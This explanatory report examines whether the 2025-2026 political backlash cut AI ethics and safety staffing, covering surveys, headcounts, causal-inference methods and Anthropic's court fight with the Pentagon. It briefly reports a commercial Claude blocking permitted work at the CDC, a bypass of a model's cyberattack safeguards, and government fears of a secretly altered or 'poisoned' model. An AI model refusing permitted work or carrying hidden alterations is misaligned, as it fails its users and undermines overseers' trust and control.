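*Diversity and Inclusion in AI* surveyed 61 people who work on AI between October and December 2024. Of these, 87% agreed that diverse data reduces bias, but only 41% said their organisations audited data for it. Asked about obstacles to policies on diversity and inclusion in AI, 54% chose a lack of clear guidelines and 13%, or about eight people, chose resistance from stakeholders. Open opposition was therefore a minor complaint in this small group shortly before the federal orders.

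The researchers' remarks about a backlash against "woke" technology are their own commentary on events in late 2024 and 2025. They write that the retreat from diversity work confirms concerns their survey raised, such as the gap between beliefs and practice. But that gap existed before the orders, and a lack of money or skill could explain it equally well. The sample also represents companies like Google or Meta poorly, since 38% of respondents worked for organisations with at most 50 employees.

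*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, run between November 2023 and March 2024. Of the 1,260 participants, 796 gave complete responses, including 354 who worked in industry. The questions covered belonging, pay, misconduct and subtle discrimination. Disabled employees reported worse experiences than their colleagues. Groups for under-represented people in AI helped distribute the survey, and the organisers offered gift cards and prize games to attract others. They expected minorities to be over-represented and some people to skip questions to get to a prize.

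This survey could serve as a baseline, though it can't measure the effect of a campaign that came later. Researchers could ask the same questions again, recruiting people in the same way, to see whether AI workers' experiences have changed since early 2024. They would still have to separate the effects of politics from those of layoffs and a harder job market.

### Renaming and self-censorship in 2025 and 2026

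Hyrynsalmi, Sánchez-Gordón and colleagues (2025), in *The Tech DEI Backlash*, studied how ten large software companies had changed their diversity programmes by February 2025. They used news articles, memos and company web pages, and did not interview anyone. They classed the companies as reducing, renaming, retaining or defending their programmes, and put some in more than one category.

A link to Oracle's diversity report now led to a page about "Human Capital Management", and the word "belonging" had appeared in many places. The researchers could not tell whether Oracle had reduced its programme or only changed the words. Google told employees in a memo that it was reviewing its programmes partly because federal contractors had to comply with new executive orders. Both cases concern diversity programmes, and neither shows what happened to the people who test AI models.

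Some of the paper's classifications are doubtful. The researchers classify Microsoft as retaining its diversity work, based mainly on a company report from October 2024, although they also write that it laid off a diversity team that year. They also attribute to Apple a sentence about the "obvious risks" of its own diversity programme, but the sentence reads like the words of the shareholders who wanted to end the programme.

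Two surveys conducted after Trump's return covered academics rather than company staff. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (Hyrynsalmi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from 280 software engineering researchers, collected in October and November 2025. The survey did not ask about politics, but a few respondents raised it. One worried about "attacks on diversity and inclusion in the US", and another complained that some conferences promoted a "usually woke" agenda. The paper quotes only eight respondents, some of whom were writing about conference costs or cultural differences. The other 272 may have felt political pressure without mentioning it, since they were not asked.

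The same paper describes a case of anticipatory compliance in detail. European researchers submitted an article about diversity to a software engineering journal with an American publisher. The editor asked them to tone down the language, for example by changing "ensuring diversity" to "ensuring accuracy", and cited one of Trump's orders against diversity programmes. That order concerned government programmes and funding and did not restrict what journals could publish, but the editor said that the publisher was a tax-exempt organisation and the article might put its editors at risk. The researchers refused to remove central parts of their findings and published the article in a venue outside the United States.

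The editor's message is better evidence than a changed web page because it gives the reason for the new wording. An observer who saw only the final wording could not tell whether the change came from the editor's fear of the government or from the office diplomacy that Ali and colleagues had recorded years earlier.

The other survey asked academics directly about federal policy. The researchers who ran it described it in The Conversation, a website for articles by academics. The 280 respondents came from a random sample of an existing panel of scientists and worked at 131 universities, in fields including biology and computer science. They reported mostly negative effects, including self-censorship, according to Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*.

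Random sampling makes this survey a better guide to how common an experience is than a survey of volunteers, although panel members may still differ from other scientists. Its results do not apply to companies, because many academics depend on federal grants and publish under their own names, while a company's ethics workers depend on an employer that may have no federal contracts.

### Who agrees to talk

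Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who took part refused to let the researchers record them. The people with the most to lose may therefore be missing from the study, which could lead it to understate the risks of speaking up.

*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), an interview study of engineers and researchers working on recommendation systems at large technology companies, notes that people who cared about fairness were probably more likely to accept the invitation, which could skew the sample. It therefore does not estimate how common any problem was. It also warns that interviewees might protect company secrets or try to make a good impression.

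Former employees are often easier to reach than current ones and freer to speak. In Blackwell's study, seven of the 16 participants who agreed to be named had worked in the industry, and six of those seven had left their companies. Of the 17 anonymous participants, 11 were current full-time employees of large technology companies.

Former employees may be more candid than current ones, but they may also be bitter, particularly if the company dismissed them, and they know little about what happened after they left. Their accounts can also make a problem seem more common than it is. If 10 of a company's 100 safety workers feel political pressure, and those 10 are more likely than the others to leave, people who felt pressure will probably make up more than 10% of the safety workers who leave.

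| Invented example | Felt political pressure | Did not | Share who felt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the company | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Stayed | 2 | 78 | 2.5% |
| All safety workers | 10 | 90 | 10% |

A researcher who interviewed only people who had left would overestimate how common pressure was by a factor of four, and one who interviewed only people who had stayed would underestimate it by the same factor. Interviewing more people from the same group would not fix either error.

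Returning to the same people, as Vaast did in 2020 and 2023, could show how political pressure reaches a team and how people respond, provided that the researcher also followed those who changed jobs. For example, an ethics worker who used the word "fairness" freely in 2024 but had dropped it by 2026 could explain who asked for the change and why.

Interviews and surveys of ethics and safety workers can seldom show why executives closed a team, because employees usually know only the reasons their managers give them, as was the case for Microsoft's ethics staff in 2022.

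## Headcounts, job advertisements and the comparison with diversity staff

Staff counts from many companies could show the effect of political pressure even if executives didn't explain their decisions. If companies exposed to the backlash cut their fairness teams while similar, less exposed companies kept theirs, politics would be a likely cause. No published study has made this comparison or otherwise estimated how the backlash changed the number of people working on AI ethics or safety. The existing counts come from companies, journalists and volunteers, who each define the work differently.

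### Microsoft's count and Google's target

Microsoft has published the most detailed figures. In May 2023 it had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, according to *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). Of these, 129 did so full time, and the rest did so as a core part of jobs in fields such as engineering, policy or sales. The group grew by 16.6% in the second half of 2023, to more than 400 people, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). The company's total workforce stayed at about 221,000 from 2022 to 2023, so responsible AI staff grew as a share of it.

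Some of the additional members were existing employees, and more than half of the group now worked on responsible AI full time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). That means at least 200 full-time staff, up at least 55% from 129 in May 2023. Either many part-time members switched to full-time work, which would be a real expansion, or Microsoft changed how it classified them.

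The starting date also makes Microsoft look better. The company finished closing its ethics and society team two months before it published the figure of 350, so the series can't show whether Microsoft ever replaced those jobs.

The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) concludes that only a small share of the company's AI workforce, at most 4%, worked on responsibility. It assumes that 400 people, many of them part-time, amounted to 300 full-time jobs, and divides that by the 7,133 AI employees that the data firm glass.ai counted at Microsoft in March 2023. The result depends heavily on how part-time staff are counted. Counting only the 129 full-time staff of May 2023 gives 1.8%, while counting all 400 people gives 5.6%.

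Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists the ranks in this community, from vice presidents to "champions" in product groups, but its section on people gives no total. The same is true of the section on people in the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). These sections therefore don't show whether the community shrank after Donald Trump returned to office. Microsoft could have left out the total to hide a cut, or because a total is hard to produce once thousands of employees do some responsible AI work.

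Microsoft does publish figures on its AI safety workload. Its red team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. These figures can rise while staff numbers fall. Microsoft has simplified its reviews so that employees answer a few factual questions and software selects the requirements that apply to their product. This lets the same number of reviewers handle more cases.

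In May 2021, Marian Croak said that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200, but she gave no deadline. A year later, former members of the team said they had seen little progress, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022). Former members may not have known about recent hiring, but Google's target is not evidence that the hiring took place. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) also measures activity, counting more than 350 exercises in 2025 by a team that tests whether Google's models produce harmful content.

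### Counting frontier safety staff

Outsiders have tried to count the people who study the risks of the most capable models. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 604 people worked full time on technical AI safety that year at companies, universities and non-profit organisations, including 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The estimate is based on web searches, an AI research tool and laboratories' published research agendas. It leaves out people who divide their time between safety and other AI research, and large companies may have many of them.

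The author's earlier model predicted only 484 people for 2025, so the field seems to have grown faster than expected. This is weak evidence about staffing at companies, because much of the growth could have been at universities and non-profits.

Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column from March, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the safety staff of the leading developers might fit on one transatlantic flight. A second-hand summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, gives the number as about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three. The summary criticises the count for not defining a safety job, which could mean anything from research on a model's goals to moderation or policy.

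The two sources put OpenAI's safety staff at 15 and, roughly a year later, about 200. The difference is much more likely to reflect different definitions of safety work than thirteenfold growth. Google DeepMind's figures have the same problem, since the estimate of 30 safety researchers evidently excludes most of the 90-person AI responsibility team that Google moved to global affairs. Measuring the effect of the backlash would require counts that use the same definition before and after the political change, and neither source provides them.

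### Job advertisements and moderators

Job advertisements are public and frequent, so they can show a change in a company's plans before its headcount changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, analysed open roles at the same four developers. Over a year, the share of roles in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Many of the new roles were for technical staff who help customers use the models.

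The share of Anthropic's openings for all other work therefore fell from 83% to 69%, but the number of safety openings may still have risen. If a developer goes from 100 openings, 10 of them in safety, to 300 openings a year later, 18 of them in safety, the safety share falls from 10% to 6% even though the company wants to hire nearly twice as many safety staff. Advertisements also don't show resignations, dismissals or internal transfers, and some of Microsoft's additional staff came from internal transfers.

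Professional profiles on sites like LinkedIn would show some of those departures. But researchers would have to identify safety workers by job title, and a company that renamed its "AI fairness" team "AI quality" would seem to have lost the whole team. Renaming is a likely response to political pressure, so the data would be least reliable where the pressure was strongest.

Moderator counts have a firmer legal basis because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language. In May 2024 the European Commission said X's filings showed that it had cut its moderators by almost 20% since October 2023 and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to 7. Those cuts came before Trump returned to office, while regulators in Brussels were demanding more moderation.

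The law does not require companies to count fairness or frontier safety staff. Adding the figures for different languages may double-count a moderator who works in both French and German. Moderator numbers can also be a poor guide to the rest of a safety department. At Twitter, safety engineers left at a much higher rate than contract moderators.

### Did fairness decline while security grew?

The best evidence comparing different kinds of safety work is a survey by McKinsey and the AI Index, a Stanford University project, with results published in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In both 2024 and 2025, business leaders in many industries and regions, though not China, reported which AI risks mattered to their organisations and which they were actively reducing.

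| Risk | Considered relevant, 2024 to 2025 | Actively reduced, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% to 74% | 55% to 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% to 72% | 53% to 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% to 63% | 50% to 53% |
| Personal privacy | 60% to 54% | 46% to 44% |
| Explainability | 40% to 36% | 26% to 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% to 30% | 29% to 22% |
| Physical safety | 6% to 7% | 9% to 5% |

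The share of organisations working on fairness fell by seven percentage points, the largest fall for any risk in the survey, while the share working on cybersecurity rose by eight. This is roughly what one would expect if political pressure had made companies avoid fairness work but had not affected their other safety work.

Companies' reactions to new technology could also explain this pattern. An AI agent that can run programs and read a company's files creates security problems that an older chatbot did not. Many fairness tests were designed for systems that rank people, such as loan applicants, and are harder to apply to an agent that writes software. Work on explainability (showing why a system gave a particular answer) also declined, even though few politicians attack it.

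Fairness work still fell by more than concern about fairness, which fell by only four points. Some organisations may have stopped working on fairness while still thinking it mattered, and political pressure could produce that gap. However, work on physical safety fell by four points while concern about it rose by one, and no political campaign explains that. Gaps of this size may reflect who answered the survey each year.

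Other answers don't suggest that leaders had turned against responsible AI in general. The share of organisations without any policy on it fell from 24% to 11%, and the share that named a lack of executive support as a main obstacle fell from 16% to 14%. The share that complained of resistance within the organisation rose from 22% to 26%, but the survey does not identify who was resisting or why.

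Stanford HAI says in its chapter highlights that "AI-specific governance roles grew 17% in 2025", but the survey results further on do not count jobs. They show that the share of organisations giving main responsibility for AI governance to such roles rose from 14% to 17%. An organisation could make that change by giving one employee a new title. The share giving that responsibility to risk and compliance departments rose more, from 13% to 19%.

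The survey therefore suggests that attention has shifted from fairness towards accuracy and security, but its results don't separate the effect of political pressure from that of technological change. Breaking down the fairness answers by country would help, since American politics should affect American companies most.

### How difference-in-differences works

Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of a policy from everything else that happened at the same time. They compare the change in a group the policy affected with the change in a similar group it did not affect.

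In an invented example, companies with large federal contracts have an average of 100 fairness staff each before an order against "woke" AI, and 70 a year later. Companies without such contracts go from 100 to 85. The contractors lost 30 people, but the other companies lost 15 without any contract at risk, presumably because of cost cutting or new technology. If the contractors would otherwise have lost 15 as well, the order cost them the remaining 15:

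(70 − 100) − (85 − 100) = −15

The calculation depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the order. Economists call this "parallel trends". Nobody can observe what would have happened without the order, but figures from earlier years can show whether the assumption is plausible. Suppose the researcher finds staff numbers from one more year:

| Average fairness staff | Two years before the final count | Just before the order | A year after the order |
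|---|---|---|---|
| Large federal contractors | 130 | 100 | 70 |
| Other companies | 115 | 100 | 85 |
| Difference | 15 | 0 | −15 |

The contractors were already losing 30 people a year before the order, perhaps because they were older companies that were reorganising anyway, and the other companies were losing 15. Neither trend changed after the order, so the best estimate of its effect is now zero. A researcher with only the last two columns would have blamed the order for 15 lost jobs per company.

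The method can also underestimate the effect of politics. If the companies without contracts cut some of their 15 jobs because they feared becoming the next target, the backlash affected both groups, and subtracting one group's cuts from the other's would remove part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. This is a serious problem with AI, because the attacks were public and every developer heard them. Few large developers sell nothing to the government, so few could serve as a comparison.

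A dozen companies would be too few in any case. Suppose six are contractors and six are not, and that the change in fairness staff typically varies by about 20 people from company to company within each group (a standard deviation of 20). The standard error of the estimated effect, which measures how far chance alone could move it, would be:

20 × √(1/6 + 1/6) ≈ 11.5

The 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 41 jobs per company to a gain of about 11. The data would be consistent with an order that caused large job losses, had no effect or even led companies to hire. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 15 jobs per company, the researcher would need nearly 30 companies in each group. There are fewer than 60 leading AI developers, so a study of this kind would have to include companies that mostly use AI, and those may respond differently.

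The McKinsey survey, which scores the maturity of organisations' responsible AI practices from 1 to 4, allows a crude version of the comparison. From 2024 to 2025 the average score rose from 2.1 to 2.2 in North America and from 2.0 to 2.3 in Europe. The difference-in-differences (North America minus Europe) is −0.2. North American organisations also improved less than those in Asia and Latin America.

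One would expect this result if American politics had discouraged the work, but it is weak evidence that it did. The scores appear to be rounded to one decimal place, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.4. There are no earlier results to show whether the regions were already diverging. The EU's AI Act also began to apply in February 2025, giving European organisations a new reason to improve. Finally, maturity scores measure practices rather than staff numbers.

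### The corporate retreat from DEI

DEI programmes are the nearest comparison. Many of the same politicians attacked them, and far more companies had them, so researchers could in principle collect a large enough sample. But in 2025 Hyrynsalmi and colleagues found little academic research on the DEI backlash, and their own study describes what companies did without estimating the causes.

The search covered only material published since 1 January 2025, so there was no earlier period to compare with and no way to show whether the retreat accelerated after Trump's election. It also included no comparison group of companies that escaped the pressure.

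Hyrynsalmi and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 companies with DEI programmes, in which one in eight planned to reduce its commitments in 2025. These companies gave the political climate as their main reason. This is more direct evidence of political influence than any available for AI safety staff, but seven in eight companies reported no such plan, which suggests that the influence was far from universal. The companies may not have carried out their plans, and reducing a commitment could mean dropping a hiring target without dismissing anybody. They may also have named politics because it sounded better than saving money.

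Total staff figures for the ten software companies in the study show that layoff counts can also overstate lasting staff losses. Microsoft laid off about 18,000 people between January 2022 and February 2025, yet its workforce grew from 221,000 in 2022 to 228,000 in 2024. Meta laid off almost 32,000, equal to 37% of its 2022 workforce, but had only 14% fewer employees in 2024 because it had also hired. News reports of layoffs in DEI or AI ethics can exaggerate losses in the same way if companies later refill the posts.

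Employees' opinions are not a good substitute for staff figures either. The study collected ratings of the companies' diversity and inclusion from Glassdoor, a website where employees anonymously review their employers. Over the previous year, the average rating had fallen at eight of the ten companies, including Apple, IBM and Adobe, which the researchers considered the most committed to DEI. It rose at Google's parent company, Alphabet, although Google had told staff it was reviewing its programmes. Most of that year came before Trump's orders, so the ratings may reflect layoffs or older complaints.

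A better study would follow the same DEI jobs at hundreds of companies for several years before and after January 2025, and compare federal contractors with other companies. It would also have to track jobs that were renamed.

### How far the comparison carries over

Even a convincing estimate of the backlash's effect on DEI staff would probably overstate its effect on AI safety staff, because the legal threats differed. Trump's order of 21 January 2025 on DEI requires federal contractors to certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. A company that certifies this falsely can be sued under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. The programme could be evidence against the company, so closing it reduces the risk.

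By contrast, a vendor that breaks the order on "woke" AI risks only losing a contract and paying removal costs, and a fairness team can help it comply. A company's lawyers therefore had a stronger reason to recommend closing a DEI programme than closing a responsible AI team.

Safety staff also do work that customers pay for. A bank that lets an AI agent read its files wants to know that an attacker can't take control of the agent, and a developer that dismissed the people who prevent this could lose the bank's business. Frontier safety teams do much of this work. Trust and safety teams have similar commercial value to platforms that depend on advertisers. DEI staff can help a company recruit, but that benefit is slower and harder to see in its sales.

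Responsible AI teams resemble DEI staff more than the other two groups do. They use some of the same vocabulary, and Trump's order applies the term DEI to what models produce. An executive who wants to avoid the subject might close both teams without asking a lawyer which one creates a legal risk. Fairness teams were also often small, so a company could close one with little disruption.

A retreat from AI fairness work would also be harder to detect than a retreat from diversity work. Many large companies published annual diversity reports, and outsiders noticed when these disappeared or changed, but few companies ever published how many people test their AI for unfairness. The lack of a visible decline in those jobs is therefore weak evidence that they survived.

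If researchers find a large effect on DEI staff, it would be more plausible that companies cut responsible AI teams for political reasons. The finding would be much weaker evidence about frontier safety teams, whose work has more commercial value and had little connection with the DEI orders.

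## The court record in Anthropic's dispute with the US government

A lawsuit can force people to produce memos and emails that show why they made a decision, which staff counts can't show. Anthropic's case against the Trump administration brought out such records in 2026, after the government tried to end the company's federal business. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She examined why officials punished the company, so her ruling can't show why a company would keep or cut its safety staff. A month later, an appeals court in Washington reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same events.

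### The contract talks

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a use by technical means. The Pentagon apparently saw no danger in the limits, since it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

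That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

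Both sides also argued in public. In a memo on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts. The memo's section on responsible AI was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The same month, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he gave the New York Times an interview on the subject.

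Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

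### The posts of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and referred to "Leftwing nut jobs". He ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, with a six-month transition for those that depended on it, such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company on X of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred companies that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence.

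The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might use the supplier's products to sabotage or subvert those systems. As of September 2026, Anthropic was still the only American company to have received this designation, according to the entry *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database of court cases.

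The two posts used the language of the wider backlash, but the contract dispute was about how the military could use a product. A government that didn't care whether a company was "woke" might also refuse to let a supplier set conditions on its operations. Lin therefore had to separate a political motive from a business one. The same two motives are hard to separate in most staffing cuts at technology companies.

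### The retaliation test

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people or companies for protected speech. Under the test Judge Lin applied, Anthropic first had to prove three things.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to have engaged in protected speech. The government's lawyers argued that the case involved only a contract position. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a post on the law blog Dorf on Law, found some merit in this view, arguing that Anthropic's refusal was principled but that "the refusal itself is not speech". The post added that a company might still have a free speech claim if the government required it to create custom expression, and that a language model is partly made of expression. Lin relied instead on what Anthropic had said privately and publicly about its limits, and on Supreme Court decisions that contract talks can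 raise matters of great public concern.

The government's response also had to be severe enough to "chill a person of ordinary firmness", meaning that it would discourage a reasonably determined person from continuing to speak. The government did not dispute this. Anthropic kept talking about AI safety, but that does not defeat its claim, because the test concerns how an ordinary person would likely react.

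Finally, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in the government's actions. Lin pointed to the insults about ideology and to the timing, since the punishment came one day after Amodei's public statement. She also thought announcing the punishment on social media before completing the legal process made little sense except as a way to make an example of Anthropic.

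Both posts accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon. Lin took this to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been courteous. That reading is questionable because, in the same sentence, Trump also complained about Anthropic's terms of service, which were part of the contract dispute. A four-page memo by Michael, the government's only written analysis of the risk, is clearer evidence that the government objected to public pressure. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

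Once Anthropic had proved these points, the government had to show that it would have done the same without any wish to retaliate, not just that it could have. This last step tests whether retaliation was a but-for cause, while the "motivating factor" step requires only that it contributed.

### Did the refusal or the speech lead to the punishment?

The government said that it designated Anthropic because the company refused the contract terms, and that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. It pointed out that Amodei had warned about AI for years, but officials acted only after Anthropic rejected their terms. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this account. Two days before Amodei's statement of 26 February, he threatened to designate the company unless it accepted the contract.

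Lin replied that Anthropic's two prohibitions had been in force for two years while the government trusted and praised the company. The files contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and Hegseth made his threat only after weeks of press coverage.

Lin also cited the government's lawyers, who said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract allowed. She concluded that signing the contract would not have prevented the designation. This is one of her weaker inferences, because the lawyers made the argument months afterward, while Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that it could avoid the designation by agreeing.

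The officials' behaviour is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the product he later called a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

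The government's technical case for the designation also changed during the lawsuit. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and outside companies test each new version first. The government did not contradict this, and its lawyers began to stress the danger of a "poisoned" future version instead. Michael's memo was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. Lin treated the change of argument and the late memo as signs that officials had first decided to punish Anthropic and then looked for a justification.

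The government gave its fullest defence at a hearing on 30 July, which *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) covered live. James Harlow, a Justice Department lawyer, said that nobody can take apart and inspect an AI model like a rifle, so the Pentagon has to trust the developer. He accepted that officials need specific facts to justify a loss of trust. His examples included Anthropic's refusal of terms, its disclosure of the talks and an executive's question about the use of Claude in a military operation. He also mentioned a 2025 incident in which a commercial version of Claude had blocked permitted work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

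Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that every advanced AI model is opaque. He said a saboteur would promise anything to get the contract and would not take a public stand over its terms. Lin added that nobody at the disease agency appeared to have thought the blocked requests were malicious, and that before the ban Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the military operation.

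Anthropic's refusal was probably a but-for cause too, because there is little reason to think Hegseth would have designated a company that had just signed his contract. But the refusal alone may not have been enough to bring about the punishment. Lin did not have to show that speech was the only cause, because the law required the government to prove that its wish to retaliate had made no difference.

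The government also asked for a more lenient test, which balances the right to speak against an agency's need to work effectively. Courts use it when an agency disciplines an employee or ends a contract. Lin said the test did not apply because the government had gone far beyond managing a contract, and that Anthropic would win under it anyway. The ban covered agencies with no role in national security, and Hegseth's lawyers admitted that he had no legal authority for his boycott.

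Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and that the company did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The harm to Anthropic and to open debate

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear, confusion or doubt about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic forecast that the full restrictions would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by several billion dollars.

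These figures come from Anthropic executives and cover worried customers and feared losses more than money already lost. The government cited news reports of the company's growth between April and June. Lin gave those reports little weight because she had blocked the restrictions on 26 March, less than a month after the posts. At the July hearing, Mongan said two agencies had paused contracts but he knew of none that had cancelled one since then.

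Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin in a brief that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" and professional debate about AI's risks. The Clearinghouse lists employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, among those who filed briefs in the case. The brief is the part of the record closest to safety workers' experience. It is evidence that some of them feared this effect, but it doesn't show how many stopped speaking. The signatories had taken a public position against the government, so they were probably less easily intimidated than many of their colleagues.

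### A second court disagrees

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. Challenges to a designation under the second, a 2018 law, must go directly to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Federal trial court, Northern California | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
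| Early decision | Blocked, 26 March | Left in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | Government violated the First Amendment | No violation |
| Latest known stage | Government's appeal against the March order open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending in November |

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain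 Risk" Designation* (2026). That description is closer to the government's account of its motives than to the one Lin later accepted.

Michael said in September that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk", the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. He could say this because Lin had cancelled only the first designation, leaving the second in place.

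On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The two judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, are Trump appointees. At a hearing in May, they had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the company were enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The judges did not divide strictly by party, since Lin was appointed by Biden but Henderson by George H. W. Bush.

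On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress had made clear what threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

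Higher courts have not yet settled whether the government retaliated against Anthropic. Lin read the record carefully and found that it did, but two appeals judges thought the record justified the Pentagon's actions. Whichever side wins, the posts and emails are good evidence of what officials wrote at the time.

### Relations outside court

The government continued to deal with Anthropic during their dispute. After the April talks about Mythos, the Commerce Department imposed export controls in June on that model and a related one, Fable. Someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to disable Mythos for all users for about two weeks before the department agreed to relax the controls. The specific security flaw makes this episode weaker evidence of political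 punishment than the February ban.

In July the Pentagon was still phasing out Claude and expected to finish by 30 September. That month a memo attacking Amodei over effective altruism circulated in the White House. Some Anthropic staff had earlier asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, but White House officials advised against it. One official told Curi and Caputo that "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

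### Did Anthropic change its staff?

Anthropic is an obvious place to check whether the backlash leads companies to cut safety staff, because no other AI developer has faced a comparable penalty. But Lin's order contains no figures on Anthropic's safety teams, and the outside estimates are not comparable over time.

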